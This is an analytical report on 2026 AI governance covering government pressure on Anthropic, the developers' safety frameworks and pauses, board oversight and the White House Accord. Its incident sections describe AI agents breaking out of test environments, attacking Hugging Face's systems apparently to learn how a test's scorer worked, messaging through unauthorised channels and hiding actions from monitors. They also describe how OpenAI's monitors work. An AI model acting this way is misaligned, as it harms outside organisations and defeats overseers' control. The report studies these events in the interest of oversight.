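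Michael put the threat more bluntly in October, when he was also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, responsible for relations with developers. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called export controls an appropriate way to deal with companies that don't cooperate and mentioned the Justice Department as another tool. He also said that Anthropic had been under controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw the jailbroken model, and that its return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion. A month earlier, he had argued for enforcing existing laws when something goes wrong rather than regulating AI before release. Export controls suit that approach because officials can act first and explain later, but developers have no rule that defines cooperation in advance.

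### What each tool can compel

| Tool | What it can compel | What it can't compel | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Government offices and their contractors stop using a product in government work | A change in the model, or an end to sales to anyone else | Against Anthropic since March |
| Export controls | Foreigners lose access at once, and in practice so may everyone | An end to training, or to internal use by American staff | Against Anthropic for 18 days in June |
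| Defense Production Act | A company fills defence orders before others and gives officials information | Probably not a new kind of model, though no court has decided | Considered in February |
| Equity stake | Whatever votes or vetoes come with the shares | Anything outside those rights | In Intel and US Steel, not in a frontier developer |
| Nationalisation | Anything the owner of a company can order | Loyalty from staff, who can leave | Never against an AI developer |

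In the week of the February deadline, officials were considering an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make Anthropic meet the military's requests. They were also preparing to exclude Claude as a risk, and a court would probably have asked how both could be justified. The act clearly lets a president require a company to fill government orders first for a product it already makes. It's much less clear that the act could make Anthropic retrain Claude to do what Anthropic had trained it to refuse. The act's power to demand information may matter more. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report very large training runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

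How much control a government stake gives officials depends on its terms. The government's 10% stake in Intel came without a board seat, so officials gained little direct say in how the company is run. At US Steel, a single "golden share" lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in a frontier developer could in principle let officials veto training runs or the release of weights. No other tool short of nationalisation would give them a direct say over a model before anyone outside the company had used it.

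### Power to stop and power to command

The events of June are evidence, but not proof, that a state can check an AI company. Within hours of a letter from one cabinet member, Anthropic withdrew a product that it said hundreds of millions of people used. Fortune (2026) described this as the most significant American intervention yet in an AI company's operations. Anthropic disagreed publicly but complied, and did nothing that looked like an attempt to override the government.

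That check depended on conditions that Cotra's company wouldn't meet. Amazon could test Fable and report what it found because Fable was on sale, and the order worked by cutting off customers. A company that kept its best system to itself would have no customers to lose, and its American employees could legally keep using the system. The restriction on foreign employees would hurt at first, because frontier developers rely heavily on foreign researchers, but it would matter less as AI took over more of the work. If a developer openly defied an order, the government would do better to turn to the owners of the chips the developer rents, which for Anthropic include Amazon.

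The other reading is that a head of government who can command a developer is the greater danger, and nonplus's estimate also puts most of the risk in routes that involve a head of government. The February dispute gives this view some support, because Hegseth wanted Anthropic to give up its veto over surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without a person's decision. Those two uses would matter most to a leader who wanted to avoid depending on soldiers' cooperation. Michael's assurance that both uses are already barred holds only while the rules and their interpretation stay the same.

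The government got the halt it wanted over Fable, but months after the deadline Anthropic still hadn't agreed to either use of Claude. That should reassure anyone who fears a commanding president more than a rogue company. But the military doesn't need every developer to agree. Michael said in February that he was already working on partnerships with other AI companies. If one of them offers a good enough model without Anthropic's conditions, Anthropic's refusal won't protect anyone.

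Courts limited the government unevenly. Judge Lin's ruling came almost six months after the blacklisting, when contractors had already spent months removing Claude. The June order lasted less than three weeks, and the threat of another still influences companies that never went to court. Officials therefore have an incentive to use short, severe measures that they can withdraw in exchange for promises.

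### Nationalisation

Nationalising a developer would give officials some of the powers its managers have now, such as ending a training run. A president probably couldn't do it alone. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The government would also have to compensate the owners of what Michael calls some of the largest businesses in the world.

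The best reason for the government to own the AI companies is that officials would have better information. The government learned about Fable's weakness from Amazon and about Astra's hacking abilities from OpenAI. Officials inside a company would know which models its staff were running, which would make Cotra's scenario of a company getting ahead in secret much less likely. A single owner could also slow every American developer at once, which no company can do to its competitors. And voters could hold somebody responsible. Congress took a similar view of nuclear weapons in 1946, when it gave a civilian commission ownership of the material for making them.

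The case against nationalisation is that a nationalised developer can't refuse the government's demands. If the state had owned Anthropic in February, "any lawful use" would have been an instruction from the owner, and any objection would have come from employees whom the government could replace. Nationalisation would also openly and legally create the partnership between an elected leader and a developer that worries nonplus. If the state merged several companies, it would lose the variety of suppliers that lets one company's AI check another's. Many foreign researchers might leave or fail to get security clearance.

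BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that Michael opposes both nationalisation and partial ownership. "We don't want government to get in the middle," he said in September. But a government that can take a product off the market by letter has some of an owner's control without buying the company or being accountable for what the company does.

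The danger of a nationalised developer would depend mostly on whom it answered to. If it answered to the president alone, he would have an AI workforce and no outside company could refuse him. Oversight by a board with members from both parties, fixed terms and a duty to report to Congress would be slower and less convenient, but it would make the developer much harder for one person to misuse. Congress would have to write those limits into the law that authorised the takeover, because a president who already controlled the developer would have little reason to accept them.

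## How OpenAI and Anthropic restrain themselves

The export order in June took Claude Fable 5 off the market but left Anthropic free to train its successor. A company's managers can stop a training run far more easily than any official can, and in 2026 managers at both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some runs. Both companies had published rules for when to hold back, but most of the stops followed accidents that those rules hardly covered.

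### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. Tests show whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If it has, the company must put certain safeguards in place, and someone with authority decides whether they are good enough.

OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two abilities, either of which puts a model at the highest level for hacking, Critical. The first is finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. A model at the level below, High, needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could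 do serious damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

Under the April 2025 edition, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a rating and safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. The same edition required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

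Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the older editions defined capability levels and the safety and security measures that each level required. Anthropic called these sets of measures AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Under the 2025 edition, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the measures were adequate, and the board approved changes to the policy after consulting a separate trust.

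Each company words its own thresholds, chooses the tests, builds the safeguards and decides whether they are sufficient, and a phrase like "many hardened systems" leaves it plenty of discretion. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but the company still writes it. Publishing one is useful because employees and outsiders can hold the company to what it said it would consider dangerous, though how useful depends on whether the company keeps its rules once they become expensive.

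### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In its original policy, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

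Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", Risk Reports with rules for outside review, and an appendix on competitors. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

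This condition makes some sense, because a company three months ahead of its rivals can stop for a few weeks and still be first, while a company level with them would fall behind. But according to Cotra, no leading company has recently been more than a few months ahead, and Anthropic itself decides whether a lead of that size is significant. In practice, the commitment would apply mainly in the runaway-lead scenario, when a company would also have the most to gain from ignoring it.

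Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as its reasons for the change, Firstpost reports. The argument is that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful developers would build the same models and Anthropic would lose its influence over how the industry develops. But every developer can say this about the others. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. One can also defend the change as more honest, since a promise that the company no longer meant to keep would have misled people who relied on it.

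Two days after version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect, Anthropic held to its contractual limits on military use of Claude. Its pledge to pause was not part of a contract, so Anthropic could withdraw it by publishing a new document. Anthropic has revised the policy often since then, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

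The old pledge might not have made much difference in 2026. Its 2025 edition set formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but Anthropic was still studying whether hacking needed one. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June despite its own doubts about the safeguards against misuse for hacking, and a pledge that didn't cover hacking would probably not have prevented the sale.

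### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's worst accident happened in July 2026 during a test of dangerous capabilities, the part of a safety framework meant to reveal danger early. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The main one responsible was an internal-only research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems.

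METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they were apparently not hostile to it.

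The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on the 20th and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

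CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments.

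A capability rating would not have prevented this, because OpenAI already knew that its models were good at hacking and was testing them for that reason. But it did not monitor the tests closely. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI writes that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It also thinks that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which would mean that customers had a safer version than its own researchers did.

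### Two weeks in August

OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a longer list of measures, chiefly a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The announcement described the pause in the past tense, so outsiders heard about it afterwards. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did some work on Astra that met new security requirements. OpenAI did not list pretraining among the work it had stopped. Leaving it out makes sense if the aim is to prevent escapes, because a model that is only learning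 to predict text isn't running code, but it also means that OpenAI hadn't stopped building more capable models.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would have paused without the attack. The announcement uses "we" throughout and doesn't name the person who made the decision.

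The most substantial change was in monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should stop the activity. Hundreds of agents can do a lot in an hour, but this would still be faster than in July, when nobody at OpenAI intervened for days.

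This monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. A developer that skipped it could put that computing power into research. Anthropic cited this competitive pressure when it withdrew its pledge.

### Astra is rated Critical

OpenAI began treating Astra as possibly Critical on 7 August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI could not rule out that rating after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. The company required the strictest security for all Astra work and kept many tasks on hold until staff moved them to secure systems. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had held back. On 1 September it formally rated Astra Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating.

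OpenAI based the decision on several tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that answers had leaked into the training data. It therefore built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and, in the process, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. These results are strong evidence of Astra's ability, though they all come from OpenAI.

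When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it also declared Astra safe enough to release. The company had trained Astra to refuse more attempts to get round its safeguards, and in its tests Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers would have to catch the rest, about one attempt in twelve.

OpenAI also put both models in a copy of the July test and gave them a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra never did. This was a good test to run, but OpenAI had designed it around an accident it had just spent weeks trying to keep from happening again. Astra's later supply-chain attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulations suggest that the improvement didn't carry over to every situation.

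It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The April 2025 edition called for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Some training of Astra continued throughout August, while OpenAI was still defining those safeguards. OpenAI could answer that this work already met the new requirements, or that it had not yet rated the model. Nobody outside the company has the authority to decide whether either answer is good enough.

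OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than seven weeks after learning that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This pause was broader than the August one because it also covered the company's own use of the models as agents. It did not cover less capable models.

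The escape came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run on the basis of new security requirements. Either those requirements were too weak or OpenAI had not applied them everywhere. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether agents could do so with more effort.

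OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. It disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the repairs. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

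During the pause, OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release it in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was the clearest case in 2026 of a developer giving up a product because of how the product behaved. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, the version it had already released.

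Shelving a release doesn't destroy the weights or stop the company from using the model once its internal controls allow it. A company that holds back an unsafe model therefore has exclusive access to it, even if its reasons are good.

### Anthropic's accidents

Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and 15 systems ran it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions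 in its own cyber testing, most by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, Anthropic chose what to stop and for how long, using its own record of incidents as evidence. Other training continued. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so the pause had little visible effect on its products.

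The pause still counts in Anthropic's favour, because by then its policy no longer contained the pledge to stop. The pauses at both companies are also some evidence against the argument that it is pointless for one company to stop alone, since OpenAI paused twice and still had one of the two or three strongest models in the world. But these pauses lasted weeks and were meant to repair the company's own systems, which also protects its business. They are little evidence of whether either company would stop for a year because nobody yet knew how to make the next model safe.

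OpenAI's delay of Astra in August and its shelving of GPT-6.1 best fit the purpose of a safety framework, because in both cases the company acted on test results before the public had the model. The other pauses came after agents had already got out, and each ended when the company judged that it had met standards it had written or revised during the pause.

### Who could overrule OpenAI's leaders

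In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The board had the legal power to do this, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

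OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control of the company when OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025. It owned only about a quarter of the shares after the reorganisation, but it can appoint and remove every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can also require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI accepted these terms in its dealings with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, so it can't drop them as easily as a policy on its website. But at the time of the reorganisation, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards.

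The committee's clearest power is over releases, but the damage in July came from a research model that OpenAI had never released, and the escape in September also came from a research model. The committee could presumably demand safeguards for research models too, but its members would first have to learn that something was wrong. Neither of OpenAI's long announcements about its pauses mentions the committee, so there is no public sign that it ordered the pauses.

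Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's safety committee and a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks the situation is extremely dangerous. In lectures published by 80,000 Hours, he said there was a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years. He would put the odds at roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and he thinks the industry should probably slow down now. He was speaking for himself, but he was on the committee when OpenAI resumed training in October. The public can't tell whether he was outvoted or believes that a halt by OpenAI alone would achieve little.

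Directors also rely on employees to tell them what managers leave out. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal investigated the firings in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI says that the researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

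They had been arguing against new model designs that might reason without writing out their steps. OpenAI's monitors read those steps to spot misbehaviour, so a model that stopped writing them would weaken the safeguards OpenAI used to justify resuming its training. Balesni had talked to a board member about a proposal to avoid such designs, and OpenAI's chief scientist has publicly raised the same concern.

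Investigators suspected that the researchers had leaked designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who denies passing anything confidential to reporters. METR had hired Greenblatt to help examine the Hugging Face logs, and OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair, but Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. In October, after their dismissal, the three wrote to the board urging more work with external safety organisations, which suggests that the ordinary channel for warning the directors may not work well.

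### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic gives the equivalent power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It doesn't run the company, so it could stop a training run only by choosing directors who would either order the chief executive to stop it or replace him.

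The seven founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other questions. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority is enough, four founders can decide those questions even if every other shareholder disagrees.

Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Roughly the same coalition brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, but at Anthropic it would have a legal route. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the founders' control ends after a further 450 days. That is about a year and a half in total, roughly the time it took the best models to go from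 struggling with hour-long programming tasks at the start of 2025 to breaking into well-known companies by the middle of 2026.

These arrangements protect Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks, but do much less to protect anyone from the founders. This is worthwhile if the founders are more cautious than the market, and they have given some evidence that they are. But the company's restraint then depends on the judgement of a few people, and only the trust could replace the directors who supervise them.

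### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and plans to list on Nasdaq. Public investors will get one vote per share, but on most matters the founders' special share will carry more votes than all of their shares combined. A takeover or a shareholder revolt against a safety pause is therefore unlikely to succeed.

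Even without a majority of votes, investors can still influence Anthropic through its share price. The company pays its staff partly in shares, and once those trade every day, employees and managers will see how much a pause costs them within minutes of announcing it. Staff at a listed company always have this kind of financial incentive. OpenAI's staff had it in 2023, when the crisis there threatened a planned sale of their shares and gave them a financial reason to want Altman back.

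In Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to competitors if it doesn't succeed. He also notes that Anthropic will admit the embedded evaluators Amodei called for in September, but will otherwise slow down only if the rest of the industry does. If managers later paused automated research, they would be stopping the work they had told investors the business depended on.

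A listing brings some outside scrutiny. Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors about serious risks, so Anthropic now has a legal reason to be accurate about its accidents. As a public benefit corporation, it must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. Before a listing, they need 2% of the shares, which would cost at least $30 billion at the valuations of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion reported in the press. After a listing, they need only $2 million worth. A philanthropist worried about safety could afford that, but so could an investor who thinks the company is too cautious.

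The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic told investors it might be unable to get insurance against a catastrophic AI incident because the damage could be so large. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so victims or taxpayers would bear any damage beyond what the company could pay. The share price will reflect the full cost of a pause but only part of the cost of a catastrophe.

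## The White House Accord and the industry's own standards body

A developer loses less by pausing if its competitors pause too. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several frontier developers called for the whole industry to slow down. Six companies signed a page of safety promises at the White House, and three of them began planning their own standards body. By early December, these efforts had not given anyone the power to make a developer wait.

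### Why developers say they can't slow down alone

Suppose two equally advanced developers would each prefer that both spend six more months on safety rather than both rush. If only one waits, it falls six months behind, loses customers and staff, and reduces the danger only slightly, because the other builds the same kind of model anyway. Each developer therefore rushes as long as it expects the other to do the same.

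The remedy depends on what a developer would do if it knew its rivals had slowed down. If it would slow down too, the industry only needs a reliable way to check that everyone is complying with the agreement. If it would try to get ahead, someone also has to be able to punish it. Executives say their own companies would keep their word. But the temptation to break it grows as AI takes over research, because a three-month head start could then be worth two and a half years of ordinary progress.

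OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work for a few weeks in 2026, but the slowdown that developers say they can't manage alone would be much longer.

### Two appeals

Employees gave the idea its name in July with an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI systems increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet as a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

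He gave no calculation for those dates. His claim about speed also goes further than Anthropic's published measurements, which had shown no sustained doubling of the pace. He may well be right, since he sees internal evidence that outsiders don't. Embedded evaluators, his main proposal, would let someone else check this kind of claim.

Amodei also addressed the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and compares studying their alignment then to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean making sure that companies take adequate time to make each model safe and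 that outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside experts with lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of "unchecked" progress.
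3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Embedded evaluators would address the problem of trust between rivals and help with Cotra's scenario, in which nobody outside a company knows what it is running internally. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Those supervisors answer to an agency that can order the bank to change, but METR, the kind of evaluator he has in mind, can only report what it finds. A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can ask them to leave. Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them, and one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed this autumn says his former colleagues are afraid to.

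The second step is the one that would slow AI development. Amodei wrote that some forms of slowdown are "legally challenging" and need government support. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to work on common standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and backed tighter limits on chip exports and distillation.

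### How his rivals responded

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI is another competitor, endorsed the essay with a qualification. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Withholding them might reduce misuse, but it would not address accidents like the one in July, which involved a model OpenAI had never released. It would also widen the gap between what developers have and what everyone else can use or inspect.

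Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the warnings irresponsible. His company sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, so he isn't a neutral judge, but neither is Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but objects to Amodei proposing the remedy. Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when he, as its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that preserved the existing order would benefit whichever company was ahead. Amodei would presumably answer that he also wants governments to impose the first step on every frontier developer, including Anthropic.

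In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself with little human involvement), and pacing of the frontier generally. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. The speed limits matter most for preventing a runaway lead because they would restrict a company's internal research rather than its products.

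### The Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI in general. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch where they signed it, but Microsoft isn't a signatory. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the main clauses.

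Under the first, each company promises internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, especially around hacking and biological and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This requirement responds directly to the summer's accidents and covers training as well as deployment, whereas a rule about releases would not have covered training. But each company designs its own controls, and none is required to stop because of a test result.

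Each company must then "empower" an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. Such a team can be effective only if managers listen to it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned managers, months before the Hugging Face attack, that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. Managers reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The accord's quoted wording doesn't require the team to be independent of the people responsible for release schedules.

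Under the third clause, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". The company chooses the auditor, and could pass with weak controls if they worked as it had planned. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. Amodei wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, which overstates the similarity. An annual review of paperwork would seem to satisfy the clause, but would probably not have caught agents exchanging messages on a makeshift board.

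Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditors and makes sure that managers act on them. This adds little at OpenAI, which already had a Safety and Security Committee with the power to halt releases. It could matter more at a company without one, but at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him.

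The Accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump calls it "morally binding", and Görgen notes that no public authority receives the audit reports. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but didn't say what they would be. The signatories accept only that turning the steps into law may make sense as the technology evolves.

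A company that announced controls it didn't have could still face claims that it had misled customers or, once its shares trade publicly, investors. But such claims would punish only lying about the controls, and a company could avoid them by promising less. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments in 2023. Those commitments didn't prevent the accidents of 2026. Some states have since begun to write audits into law.

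### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority, so its members can act only through the powers of their own agencies.

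The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day window, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

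They did demand information. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and they warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. Michael is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which would make the White House less dependent on developers volunteering bad news, as OpenAI did over Astra. The Force can't fine anyone for staying silent, but after June developers have reason to take Michael's threat of export controls seriously.

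But developers can report only what they notice. Görgen writes that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and that the company did not notice until researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found out. In another case, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A system for reporting to the US government helps a foreign government in that position only if US officials pass the warning on.

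On 3 December, members of the Force met the six signatories and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

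So three months after signing, some signatories might still not have an auditor. Oddly, a company must also hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. The first committee meetings may have little to review beyond plans. Still, outsiders can now check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day, which they couldn't do with the September text. The results will come in shortly before the Force's own deadline.

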